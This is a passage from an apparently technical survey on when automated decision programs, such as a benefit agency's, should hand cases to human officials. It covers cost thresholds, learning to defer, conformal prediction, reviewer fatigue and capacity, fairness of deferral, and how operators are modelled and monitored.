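If the program decides, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If an official decides, the agency always pays h and still loses L whenever the official is wrong, which averages h + e × L. The program should therefore hand the case over when

(1 − p) × L > h + e × L.

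Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000, a review costs 40, and officials get 15% of cases like the parent's wrong. Automating the parent's case costs 0.2875 × 1,000 = 287.5 on average, and handing it to an official costs 40 + 0.15 × 1,000 = 190, so the program should hand it over. If officials get 30% of such cases wrong, handing it over costs 40 + 0.30 × 1,000 = 340 on average, and automation is cheaper.

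Dividing by L turns the rule into a threshold, so the program hands over a case when p is below 1 − e − h/L, which is 0.81 for the better officials and 0.66 for the worse ones. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) leaves out the reviewer's errors and gives a threshold of 1 − h/L, or 0.96 here. An agency that used this simpler threshold would send officials many cases in which a review costs more than it saves. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) includes the reviewer's errors.

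A single L is also too simple, because refusing a claimant wrongly usually does more harm than paying one wrongly. Suppose the loss is 1,000 for a wrong refusal and 200 for a wrong payment. The parent has a 0.2875 chance of not being entitled, so paying automatically has an expected loss of 0.2875 × 200 = 57.5. The figure for a review is 155.5 if officials make 15% errors in both directions, so the program should pay. If the probabilities are reversed, so that the claimant has a 0.7125 chance of not being entitled, the expected loss is 287.5 for refusing automatically, 142.5 for paying and 104.5 for a review. The program should then hand the case over, even though its confidence is the same as in the first case.

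The result depends heavily on whose losses the agency counts. A claimant who wrongly loses a benefit may fall behind on rent, and the agency doesn't pay for that. If the agency counted only its own costs and set L at 200 for every error, automating the parent's case would cost 57.5 and reviewing it 70, so the program would keep the case rather than hand it over. The formula also leaves out the law. If a statute reserves the judgement of good cause to an official, the agency can't automate that judgement, however much a review costs.

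### The reject option

The idea of letting a program decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two of Chow's papers, one on an optimum recognition system and one on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Under Chow's rule, a program gives the most probable answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects the case.

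Two figures describe how such a program performs. *GLiDE* (2026) calls them coverage, the share of cases the program decides itself, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. A program that decides 700 of 1,000 cases and gets 21 of them wrong has 70% coverage and 3% selective risk. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually selective risk too.

Chow assumed that the program knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports a later finding by Fumera and colleagues that Chow's rule works badly when the estimates are far off. One of Saka's examples shows how this can happen. A father had lost a paternity claim because he brought it too late, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. A language model estimated from the facts that the probability of a violation was 0.70. Saka then combined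 the model's scores for the nine paragraphs as if they were independent evidence, starting from a base rate of about 90%, and the probability fell to 0.121. With a confidence threshold of 0.81, a program would have handed over the case at 0.70, but at 0.121 it would have been 88% confident that there was no violation and issued that wrong answer.

Chow's rule also doesn't account for who takes the rejected case. Handing it to someone who is no better than the program at that kind of case adds cost without reducing errors.

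### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which a model learns both how to decide cases and when to defer them, or hand them over, to a particular expert.

Training requires past cases with the facts, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The system receives one penalty point for every wrong final answer, whoever gave it. If r is 1 when the system hands a case over and 0 when it keeps it, the training objective is to minimise the average of

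(1 − r) × [1 if the model is wrong] + r × [1 if the expert is wrong].

The best possible rule hands a case over when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. This is more precise than using the expert's overall error rate for every case. An official who gets 15% of cases wrong overall might get 5% wrong when the evidence is medical and 40% wrong when it concerns cancelled trains.

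Ordinary training methods can't minimise a count of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag devised a substitute in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). They add "hand over" to the list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct answer, and also the score of "hand over" if the expert was right. When the system runs, it picks the option with the highest score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same best rule. The basic objective includes no penalty for using the expert's time, but *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a version whose penalty for handing over is a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount, the same form as h + e × L.

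*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) tested learning to defer on 24,783 tweets that a model or an expert had to classify as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. The standard method got between 90.7% and 93.0% of the final answers right, depending on the expert, and a version that allowed for changes in the expert's accuracy over time gained about one percentage point. The experts were simulated, and at any given moment each was equally likely to be right about every tweet, so the test could not show whether the system learns which tweets an expert is better at classifying.

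*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) used the answers of real annotators. Its method kept about 52% of the cases, handed over the rest, and was more accurate than the model alone. A rival method was only slightly less accurate, at about 95%, but it handed over every case and so automated nothing. Comparing the two methods on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

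Learning each expert's strengths takes a lot of data, which is a serious obstacle for a benefit agency. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) compares its approach with methods that needed 8,000 labelled cases from each expert on one task and 50,000 on another. Few officials will ever decide 8,000 "good cause" cases. A change of staff can also require costly retraining, and some officials will leave before the system has learned their strengths.

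### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction needs much less data because it works with a finished model. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of plausible answers:

1. Set aside past cases with known outcomes that the model did not learn from.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model found the truth surprising.
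3. Choose a permitted miss rate, such as 10%, and find the score that about 90% of these cases do not exceed.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than that.

With 99 past cases and a miss rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.60, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.40. The parent's set then contains only "keeps the benefit", because "loses the benefit" has a probability of 0.2875. With a miss rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.25, so the parent's set contains both answers.

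Bary and colleagues turn this into a hand-over rule. The system accepts an answer if it is the only one remaining. If several remain, it passes the case to the expert who has been best at telling those answers apart. The rule required 840 labelled cases per expert on the first task and 1,500 on the second.

The method guarantees that the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, if new cases come from the same mix as past ones. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. But it is an average over cases, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that applied researchers sometimes misread it as a guarantee for each individual case, which no method can provide without further assumptions about the data.

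A guarantee that the set of possible answers includes the right one in at least 90% of cases doesn't limit the error rate among automated decisions to 10%. When there are only two possible answers, a set with both is always right. If 60% of cases get both answers and go to a human operator, all the permitted misses (10% of all cases) can fall on the other 40%, and a quarter of the automated decisions could be wrong.

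Conformal prediction can also fail on rare outcomes. Singh and colleagues tested it on 15 data sets, including loan defaults, card fraud and hospital readmissions. The method gives a set of possible answers for each case, and the sets were meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. With the standard method, they did so for only 30.5% of rare cases on average, and for fewer than 1% of truck failures with some models. Calculating a separate cut-off for each outcome raised the average to 92.2%, but also raised the share of cases handed over from 12.5% to 38.3%.

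Whether handing over cases is worthwhile depends on how much loss each review adds. Singh and colleagues count a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 10. On average, separate cut-offs reduced the loss from errors to 0.143 per case, from 0.340 for a program that decided everything. These averages appear to leave out any loss from the reviews themselves. Dividing the reduction of 0.197 by the 38.3% of cases handed over gives a break-even loss of about 0.51 per review, or half the loss from a false alarm. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

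### A test on human rights cases

Saka, who works for a legal AI company, tested a hand-over rule on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The program predicted from the facts whether the Court found a violation. It scored paragraphs by the words they contained, without a language model. Saka compared an ordinary conformal rule with a tuned one that directly limits the error rate among automated decisions and sets a separate threshold for each outcome. The last row shows the expected result of choosing the same number of cases at random.

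| With a target of 95% | Ordinary rule | Tuned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases automated | 29.1% | 14.0% |
| Accuracy on those cases | 85.9% | 96.8% |
| Share of the program's errors sent to review | 72.1% | 96.3% |
| Share expected from random selection | 70.9% | 86.0% |

The ordinary rule was hardly better than chance at picking out errors. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right more often than the ordinary rule was on the cases it automated. The tuned rule clearly did better, but it left 86% of the work to people.

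The tuned rule also failed to limit errors on the rare outcome, cases without a violation. Saka repeated the test with 200 random divisions of the data, and the error rate for these cases exceeded the promised limit in 46% of the divisions. Such a limit is hard to guarantee with few cases. To be 95% sure that an error rate is below 5%, an agency needs at least 59 automated decisions of that kind without a mistake, and it may not have 59 past cases about sick children.

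### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

A confidence threshold catches only the errors the program is unsure about. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that analyse geospatial images under conditions increasingly unlike those in their training data. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions normally improves accuracy on the rest. As conditions changed, this gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models the remaining predictions were less accurate than the full set. On average, the models made confident errors associated with the change in conditions on about 10% of the test images.

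The benefit agency would face the same problem if a new booking app began sending claimants to the wrong address. Notes about the app might resemble old notes about people who had simply gone to the wrong place, and the program would refuse these claimants with high confidence. The conformal guarantee would not help, because the new cases no longer come from the same mix as the old ones.

The agency might not notice these errors for a long time if it learned only from the cases it handed over. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a system that becomes too optimistic about one kind of case stops handing it over, and so stops receiving the corrections that would show its mistake. The paper's algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy until enough reviews have come in. That protects a new system, but the booking app would cause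 errors in cases the system already trusted. A simple safeguard is to also send officials a random sample of confident decisions, and to hand over any case that looks unlike past ones, however confident the system is.

### Unequal deferral

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that a hand-over rule can improve average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. If the program's confidence predicts its errors poorly for one group, the threshold improves accuracy less for that group than for others, and this difference is not visible in the average.

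The rule can also send some groups to review far more often than others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict pupils' answers but make no prediction about 20% of the time. This rate was 19–22% for every gender, but it rose from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. An uneven rate therefore doesn't prove unfairness. In the benefit system, claimants who write in a second language might wait longer because the program can't interpret their notes, but they would also avoid a hasty refusal. The agency needs to compare waiting times and errors in final decisions across groups, as well as hand-over rates.

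*Predict Responsibly* added a fairness term to the training objective, for example to equalise false positives and false negatives. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), that approach requires each person's group when the system runs, which an agency may not have or be allowed to use. Equalising conformal guarantees across groups can also make decisions more unequal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people prediction sets to help them decide. Sets that contained the correct answer equally often for every group led to more unequal decisions than ordinary sets did, while sets of equal size reduced the inequality.

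Uneven hand-overs may also affect the reviewers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three hand-over methods on chest X-rays, some of which showed a rare condition. When the methods handed over about 10% of all X-rays, they handed over 38% to 48% of those with the condition. In a separate experiment, 226 people each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. They correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Long runs of the same answer may have made people doubt their judgement.

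Laypeople sorting galaxies are a poor stand-in for benefit officials, but the result is still a reason not to estimate e from an official's ordinary caseload. The cases a program hands over are a different mix and usually harder, so the agency should measure e on those cases.

### Fixed reviewer capacity

The cost threshold is right only if an official is always free. Saketos and colleagues account for the queue by having a system hand over a case only if the expected loss from automating it exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting. Suppose each day of waiting costs 5 and the agency's officials finish one such case a day. If 18 cases are already in the queue, the parent's case would take 19 days, which adds 95 to the review cost of 190. The total of 285 is just below the expected loss of 287.5, so the program hands the case over. With 19 cases in the queue, the total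 is 290 and the program decides the case itself. If the delay to later claimants were also counted, the program would stop handing over such cases at a shorter queue.

This makes sense for routine questions to a chatbot, but it would make the parent's access to an official depend on how many people had applied that month. The agency could instead keep paying the benefit while the case waits, so that the claimant loses less by waiting. Saketos and colleagues also assume that experts are always right, and *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which studies queues in content moderation, assumes that human reviewers can observe a post's true cost. Neither model includes officials who make more mistakes as the queue grows.

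Other methods set a fixed limit on the number of cases each reviewer receives. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) applies the limit to each batch of cases, such as one working day's, because a workload that balances over a month can still overwhelm a reviewer on a single day. If more cases pass the cost test than officials can take, the agency should start with those where a review saves the most. The saving in the parent's case is 287.5 − 190 = 97.5.

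### Training labels that hide disagreement

For a vague term, the program's confidence may be wrong because of how its designers prepared the training data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. Designers usually keep only the majority's label. A model trained this way matched the majority on 80% of the posts where all three people agreed but on only 58% of the others. When it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.71. With a handover threshold of 0.66, many of those errors would never have reached a reviewer.

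Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a model to imitate each annotator separately and then averaged the results. Its confidence in such errors fell to 0.50. They regard this as a failure because accuracy on disputed posts also fell, to 55%. But they measured accuracy against the majority label, which on a disputed post reflects the view of only two of the three annotators. A model that is unsure where people disagree is more useful for deciding when to hand a case to a human operator.

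In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected votes from the European Court of Human Rights and found that the judges split on about 7% of the alleged violations. Models trained on the outcomes reflected these splits only weakly, so their confidence would be a poor guide to which cases divide the judges.

Disagreement among officials also distorts the cost rule. Suppose 70% of officials would accept the parent's reason, and the agency counts a decision as right if a second, randomly chosen official agrees with it. A program that accepts the reason is right 70% of the time. An official picked at random is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so e is 0.42 and the rule favours automation even if reviews are free. The same happens whenever officials are divided unevenly, because the program always gives the majority's answer and some officials don't. The agency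 would then automate the cases on which its officials disagree. It should measure p and e against tribunal decisions or the conclusions of a panel that has discussed the case, and hand over any case that depends on a flagged term even when the cost rule favours automation.

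## Choosing between automation and an operator who may fail

The simplest hand-over rule uses the same error rate for every official. But an official may decide well in the morning and badly after six hours of interviews, and a trainee may struggle with a case that a colleague finds easy. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe a system that uses the operator's condition to estimate how likely the operator is to succeed at that moment. It calls the operator only if the expected result is better than that of acting alone.

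### A sensor network that outgrows its servers

The test case is an industrial program that collects readings from wind towers, solar panels and other equipment for renewable energy companies. Computers called processor nodes request data from the devices and pass it to a database. When new devices join the network and the active nodes are already full, the system needs another node, which either the software or an operator can add.

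| | Automatic action | Manual action |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds the node | The feedback loop | An operator, after a text message from the system |
| What changes | Only the new devices go to the new node | The operator can redistribute old and new devices across all nodes |
| Gain in data requests per second | 80 | 150 |
| Extra running cost per hour | $1 | $1 |
| Time allowed | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |

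The manual action achieves more but takes longer, and the operator may fail. The manual plan therefore has the system start the automatic action if some devices still have no node after 50 seconds.

The system scores its condition at each moment with a utility function:

utility = 0.8 × (requests per second ÷ maximum) + 0.2 × (1 − active nodes ÷ available nodes).

Performance counts four times as much as running costs, and the total over the whole period decides which plan is better.

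### Opportunity, willingness and capability

To estimate the operator's chance of success, Cámara and colleagues adapted a scheme that Eskins and Sanders had devised for security problems in which people's behaviour affects the outcome. It has three parts:

- Opportunity is whether the operator can act at all. It is 1 if the operator is on site and free, and 0 otherwise. The system considers the manual plan only when it is 1.
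- Willingness covers temporary influences on the operator's readiness to do the task. In the test case it depends on stress, from 0 to 10, and equals (10 − stress)/10.
- Capability covers lasting attributes. In the test case it depends on training, from 0 to 1. It equals training/3 below 0.4, training itself from 0.4 to 0.8, and 1 above 0.8.

The chance that an available operator succeeds is willingness times capability. An operator with training of 0.7 and stress of 2 has a capability of 0.7 and a willingness of (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, so the chance is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. At the same stress level, an operator with training of 0.3 has a capability of 0.1 and a chance of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and one with training of 0.9 has a capability of 1 and a chance of 0.8.

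Cámara and colleagues did not fit these illustrative functions to data about operators, and the functions have some odd consequences. For example, raising a calm operator's training from 0.39 to 0.40 triples the chance of success, from 0.13 to 0.40, and an expert at the highest stress level is certain to fail. A stress score also cannot fully measure "willingness", since a person can be stressed but determined, or relaxed but uninterested.

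### The stochastic game

A stochastic game is a mathematical model in which players take turns and some actions have chance outcomes. *Architectural Stability Reasoning using Self-Awareness Principles* (2019) formally defines it for self-adaptive systems as a set of players, a set of states, each assigned to one player, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state. The player assigned to the current state chooses the action.

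Cámara and colleagues use two players. One is the system, which includes the operator and tries to collect as much utility as possible. The other is the environment, which they treat as an opponent that tries to keep the total low. For the operator with a 0.56 chance of success, the manual plan runs like this:

1. The system notifies the operator and collects the utility of its present condition.
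2. The environment moves the clock forward one step, and the system collects utility again. This repeats until the operator's time is up.
3. With probability 0.56 the new node works and the request rate rises. With probability 0.44 the attempt has failed, and the system starts the automatic action.
4. The system keeps collecting utility until time 200, when the game ends.

A program called a model checker then works out the highest expected total that the system can guarantee, whatever the environment does. It accounts for all possible histories and their probabilities, whereas a simulation would try only a sample. Cámara and colleagues ran the model checker on each plan under each combination of training and stress, and selected the plan with the higher total.

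In this test, though, the environment only advances the clock and never hurts the system, so the "game" is an ordinary expected-utility calculation for one player. An opponent would matter if, for example, the network could slow down at the worst moment. In the benefit agency, the opponent could represent a surge of claims just after the only free official has taken a long case.

An expected total can also hide bad outcomes for some individuals. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), which concerns systems that combine people, computers and physical equipment, puts a learned model of the person into a different kind of game. It then looks for a strategy that meets its objective for every behaviour the system cannot control. This guarantee is stronger than a good average, but there may be no such strategy when people can make almost any mistake.

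### What the choice gained

| Policy | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Always use the automatic plan | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first, with the automatic fallback | 114.66 |
| Choose the better plan for each combination of training and stress | 118.17 |

The system chose the operator in 45.12% of the combinations. Choosing by the operator's state gave the best average. Cámara and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.93, or 7.94% over the automatic approach, but a footnote defines this as the gap between the better and the worse plan in each state. That overstates the gain, because nobody would deliberately pick the worse plan every time. Based on the averages, the gain is 5.42 (about 4.8%) over always automating and 3.51 (about 3.1%) over always asking the operator first.

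All the gain over automation comes from the 45.12% of combinations in which the system chose the operator. In those combinations, the gain averages 12.0 (5.42 ÷ 0.4512), or nearly 11%. The overall gain therefore depends on how often real operators are in a condition that would lead the system to choose them. The published averages weight every combination equally, so a complete novice at the highest stress level counts as much as a calm expert. A plant with only calm experts would do just as well by always asking them first.

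The system sometimes calls an operator who will probably fail. Calling an operator was worthwhile up to a stress level of 8, where even a fully trained operator has only a 0.2 chance of success. It was never worthwhile when the operator's training was below 0.4, which gives at most a 0.13 chance. The break-even chance of success must therefore lie between 0.13 and 0.2. It is this low because a failed attempt does little harm beyond the delay. The system can detect after 50 seconds that devices still have no node, and the automatic action then solves most of the problem.

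In a benefit agency, by contrast, if an official wrongly refuses the parent of the sick child, nothing in the file shows the mistake, so no fallback starts. With the costs used earlier for the parent's case, an official would have to be right more than 75% of the time to be worth calling. An agency that borrowed the method but tolerated as much operator failure as the sensor network does would hand cases to people who are likely to get them wrong.

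The model also assumes that the automatic action never fails, which makes automation look better than it would be in practice. It further assumes that the operator shares the system's goals. Cámara and colleagues acknowledge that people may have motives that conflict with policy, and planned to make operators separate players. For example, an official who fears criticism for overpayments may refuse borderline claims. Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, do treat the human and the machine as separate players, with compatible objectives but different attitudes to risk, and the machine has to learn the human's preferences. Their human is the person the machine serves, such as a taxi passenger or an investor, so the work covers only part of the problem. The operator may also not respond at all. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing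 shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) allows for this by making the response depend on the operator's workload and attention.

The 2015 study represented operators with mathematical functions and involved no live operators. Under these functions, the best plan can depend on the operator's condition, but the results provide no evidence that the functions describe real people. A follow-up chapter by Cámara, Garlan and colleagues (2016), *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems*, examined how different business preferences change the outcome. Later work sometimes cites the 2015 study for more than it can support. For example, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites it for the statement that bringing people into the decision loop may offer considerable benefits.

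### Weighing risk beside benefit and cost

The sensor network's utility function covers performance and running costs but not harm to people. This omission is tolerable when the worst outcome is a late reading from a wind tower. Weyns, Avgeriou and colleagues (2022) argue in *Specification Architectural Viewpoint for Benefit-Cost-Risk-Aware Decision-Making in Self-Adaptive Systems* that a system should estimate each option's benefit, the one-off cost of making the change, and the risk to users and others.

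The example is a health service that monitors elderly people through wearable devices. It buys medical analysis, drug deliveries and alarms from outside companies and can switch companies. The table compares two possible combinations of companies. Benefit measures the improvement in reliability and resource use over the current combination, and cost is the effort of testing the new services.

| | Option A | Option B |
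|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 24.5 | 29.0 |
| Cost | 4 | 6 |
| Benefit divided by cost | 6.13 | 4.83 |
| Risk to patients' data, from 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Risk to patients' health, from 1 to 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Combined risk (0.2 × data + 0.8 × health) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Final score | 2.17 | 1.81 |

The final score is half the benefit-cost ratio minus half the combined risk. Option A scores higher, although it carries the higher risk to patients' health. Option B would score higher only if risk received more than about two-thirds of the weight. Weyns and colleagues leave the weights to the system's stakeholders.

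Like the weights, the unit of cost is arbitrary, and it affects the result because the formula subtracts a risk level from a ratio whose size depends on that unit. If engineers measured testing in units a quarter as large, the costs would be 16 and 24 and the ratios 1.53 and 1.21. Option B would then win with the same weights, services and patients. Weyns and colleagues say that benefit and cost need comparable scales, but their example uses the raw numbers. Anyone who copies the example should first check whether a change of units reverses the decision.

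A safer part of the proposal lets a system rule out options above a risk threshold before it adds anything up. Otherwise, low risks of other kinds can mask a very high risk of one kind. If the health service accepted only the lowest level of health risk, the system would rule out option A before anyone compared costs.

This approach suits the benefit agency better than a single score. Suppose the parent's case comes up late in the afternoon, when the only free official is exhausted. The program could refuse the claim, give the case to the tired official, or keep paying the benefit until a rested official can decide in the morning. If the agency rules out any option with a substantial risk of a wrongful refusal, waiting may be the only option left, whatever another day's benefit costs. The proposal remains untested, since the health service example only illustrates the arithmetic.

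### When each hand-over changes the operator

In the sensor-network model, calling the operator doesn't affect the operator's stress, but real work tires people, so handing over one case also affects the next. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018), each assigned task moves the operator a random distance away from the state of best performance, and each skipped task brings the operator closer to it. In a case study in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a drone operator's accuracy depends on proficiency, workload and fatigue.

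Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, add a warm-up period. Accuracy first rises to a peak and then falls according to

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m))).

Here n is the number of cases the person has handled, base is the lowest accuracy, k sets how steep the decline is, and m is the point at which accuracy has fallen halfway from the peak to the base. One of their example curves has a peak of 0.95, a base of 0.5 and a k of 0.09, with m at half the length of the session. In a session of 200 cases, the person's accuracy would start at 0.80, reach 0.95 after five cases, and then fall to about 0.89 after 80 cases, 0.73 after 100 and 0.56 after 120.

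The system learns by trial and error when to hand over, within upper and lower limits on the person's share of the work. A good policy must account for future cases, because an unnecessary hand-over now leaves the person less reliable when the software later meets a case it can't handle. In tests on four sets of images, the system was more accurate than earlier methods that handed over the same share of cases. But Zhang and colleagues simulated the people with the same kind of curve that the system was designed for. Their simulated people also recover only between sessions, so a lunch break during a session has no effect.

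Fatigue is a real risk. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If officials' judgement varies as much, the time of day could affect a claimant's chances more than many of the facts in the file.

Giving the late cases to software is a strange remedy, however, because it would treat two parents with identical files differently if one case arrived at ten in the morning and the other at four in the afternoon. The sensor network has to act within seconds, so the only options are the software and whoever is on duty. A benefit decision can usually wait until the next day, provided that the agency keeps paying in the meantime. The agency can therefore limit how many difficult cases an official decides in a day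 and leave the rest for the next morning, without having to predict when anyone will get tired.

### Tests on people

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, tested a model of this kind on people. As a robot collected objects from shelves, a participant supervised it while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball. For each object, the robot either acted alone or asked the participant to steer it by joystick. Participants could also interrupt the robot and take over. When the robot acted alone, it succeeded 96% of the time if its path was clear and 75% if something blocked it.

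Eleven students each completed 60 trials, and the researchers used the data to model how trust in the robot and engagement in the ball task changed. Success raised trust and failure lowered it, while a request for help usually raised it. Participants were most likely to interrupt when trust and engagement were low and the object was hard to reach.

The resulting policy asked for help only with hard objects, when the participant's engagement or trust was low. It estimated engagement and trust from the participant's interruptions and performance on the ball task, without asking for ratings or using body sensors. Five new participants tried this policy and a simpler one that always acted alone. The median score was 65.75 with the new policy and 57 with the simpler one, and participants interrupted 16 times instead of 23.

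This result is encouraging, but the experiment had only five participants. The simpler policy never asked for help, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from estimating the participant's state and how much came from asking for help at all. A policy that asked for help with every hard object would have been a better comparison. The scoring also gave one point for each request, whatever the participant then did with the joystick, so the experiment provides little evidence about operators who may fail.

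Lloyd's (2016) master's thesis, *Determining the Effectiveness of Human Interaction in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, came closer to the original three-part model. It describes stock-prediction software that measures opportunity, willingness and capability through electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. Lloyd reports that the three measures predicted whether the software did better alone or with a person, and that willingness was the best predictor. If that result held more widely, it would be awkward for agencies, because willingness is the hardest of the three to measure without intruding on people.

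### Measuring the operator

An operator's opportunity to take a case is easy to measure, because a duty roster and a list of open cases show who is present and free. However, an operator who appears free may be on the phone with a claimant.

An operator's capability can be measured when the result of the work is plain, such as whether a new node serves its devices. Mou and colleagues use such results to track an expert's reliability while the system runs. Their software takes into account whether the expert's last checked decision was right when it adjusts its hand-overs. A benefit agency may wait months for a tribunal's ruling, which is too late to respond to an official's tiredness on the day of the decision. The agency could instead mix into officials' work a few cases on which an experienced panel has already agreed. That would detect lapses of attention, but only in clear cases. In a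 borderline case about "good cause", an official who disagrees with the panel may be fully alert but draw the line elsewhere. A system that treated the disagreement as a sign of low capability would gradually send such cases to officials who think like the panel.

Stress is harder to measure, because heart rate rises with coffee and climbing stairs as well as with anxiety. Workplace conditions also interfere. *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024) describes a task-allocation experiment with 20 machine operators in which vibration, noise and other factors spoiled so much data that the analysis included only 14 operators. To turn even a perfect stress reading into a probability of success, someone would have to find out how stress affects decisions about good cause. The straight line in the sensor-network model is only a guess at that relationship.

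Monitoring an operator with sensors makes more sense when a lapse can kill someone within seconds. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, propose a feedback loop that tracks a driver's eye movements and heart rate, estimates attentiveness, and responds with alerts or a change of speed. This makes the driver safer immediately, and the system tries to restore the driver's attention before relying on it.

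### Whether to monitor officials

An official in a benefit office gets much less from such monitoring. Employees can't easily refuse a headset or heart-rate strap their employer wants them to wear, and a record of their daily stress could influence promotions or dismissals long after it has served its purpose. Monitoring may also cause some of the stress it measures. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble treats fatigue as a physical state outside the ban, but a system that measured officials' stress to allocate cases could well be banned.

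Less intrusive information meets most of an agency's needs. The case system already records how many difficult cases an official has handled since their last break, and a limit based on that number treats all officials alike. An agency could also let officials report their own condition by pressing a button that stops new hand-overs for an hour, with no reason required. Some would use it too often and others never, especially if managers counted each official's presses, so the agency should keep only team totals.

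Team totals also show staffing and workload problems that an individual stress score would hide. If half the office presses the button every afternoon, the agency has too few officials or gives them too many hard cases. A planner that responded by automating more of the afternoon's decisions would keep the queue short, so managers would have no reason to hire more officials.

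## Notifying, informing and relying on the human reviewer

If the program hands the parent's case to an official who is rested and free, the quality of the decision depends on what the official learns about the case, how soon they learn it, and how strongly the program's output influences the result. Most formal work on these questions concerns systems that act within seconds, such as websites under attack and rescue drones, so some of it applies poorly to a benefit office.

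### People on the loop

Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, report that practitioners want people on the loop, supervising the system rather than taking part in every step. A person whom the system consults constantly becomes a bottleneck, and supervision is also meant to keep staff from misusing the automation or giving up on it. The guidelines draw on a survey of 113 practitioners and on working sessions with 20 participants at a research meeting. The published survey counts give this preference little direct support. Only five comments on missed opportunities concerned human involvement, and four of those were about personalisation.

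The bottleneck is plausible, but supervision has drawbacks too. A supervisor who spent ten seconds on each of 2,000 automated decisions a day would need more than five hours, and ten seconds is too short to notice a doubtful reading of "good cause". People also stop watching a system that rarely fails. The Parliament Magazine recounts the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and it alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision.

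A benefit agency can divide the work by type of case. Officials should be in the loop for every case that depends on a flagged term, and on the loop for the rest, checking random samples and watching for unusual totals. In their survey of generative AI, Li and colleagues name three aims for systems with people on the loop: learning users' preferences, making the system transparent, and dividing work between people and software. Under the first aim, the program may learn how an official likes a file laid out, but it shouldn't learn how that official likes to decide "good cause" and tailor its advice to match.

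### MAPE-K for human-machine teams

The standard description of the MAPE-K loop hardly mentions people. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds tasks to each phase so that people and software can work as partners. Its example is a fleet of drones that searches for a drowning person and can drop a flotation device. With a human in the loop, a drone waits for someone to dispatch it and asks for input on specific tasks. With a human on the loop, it may start a delivery by itself, but a person can cancel it. In a team, the person and the drone decide together whether to drop the device, because a rescue boat may be about to reach the victim and a falling device could get in the way.

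The last column of the table applies the same additions to the benefit agency.

| Phase | What the extended loop adds | Rescue drones | Benefit agency |
|---|---|---|---|
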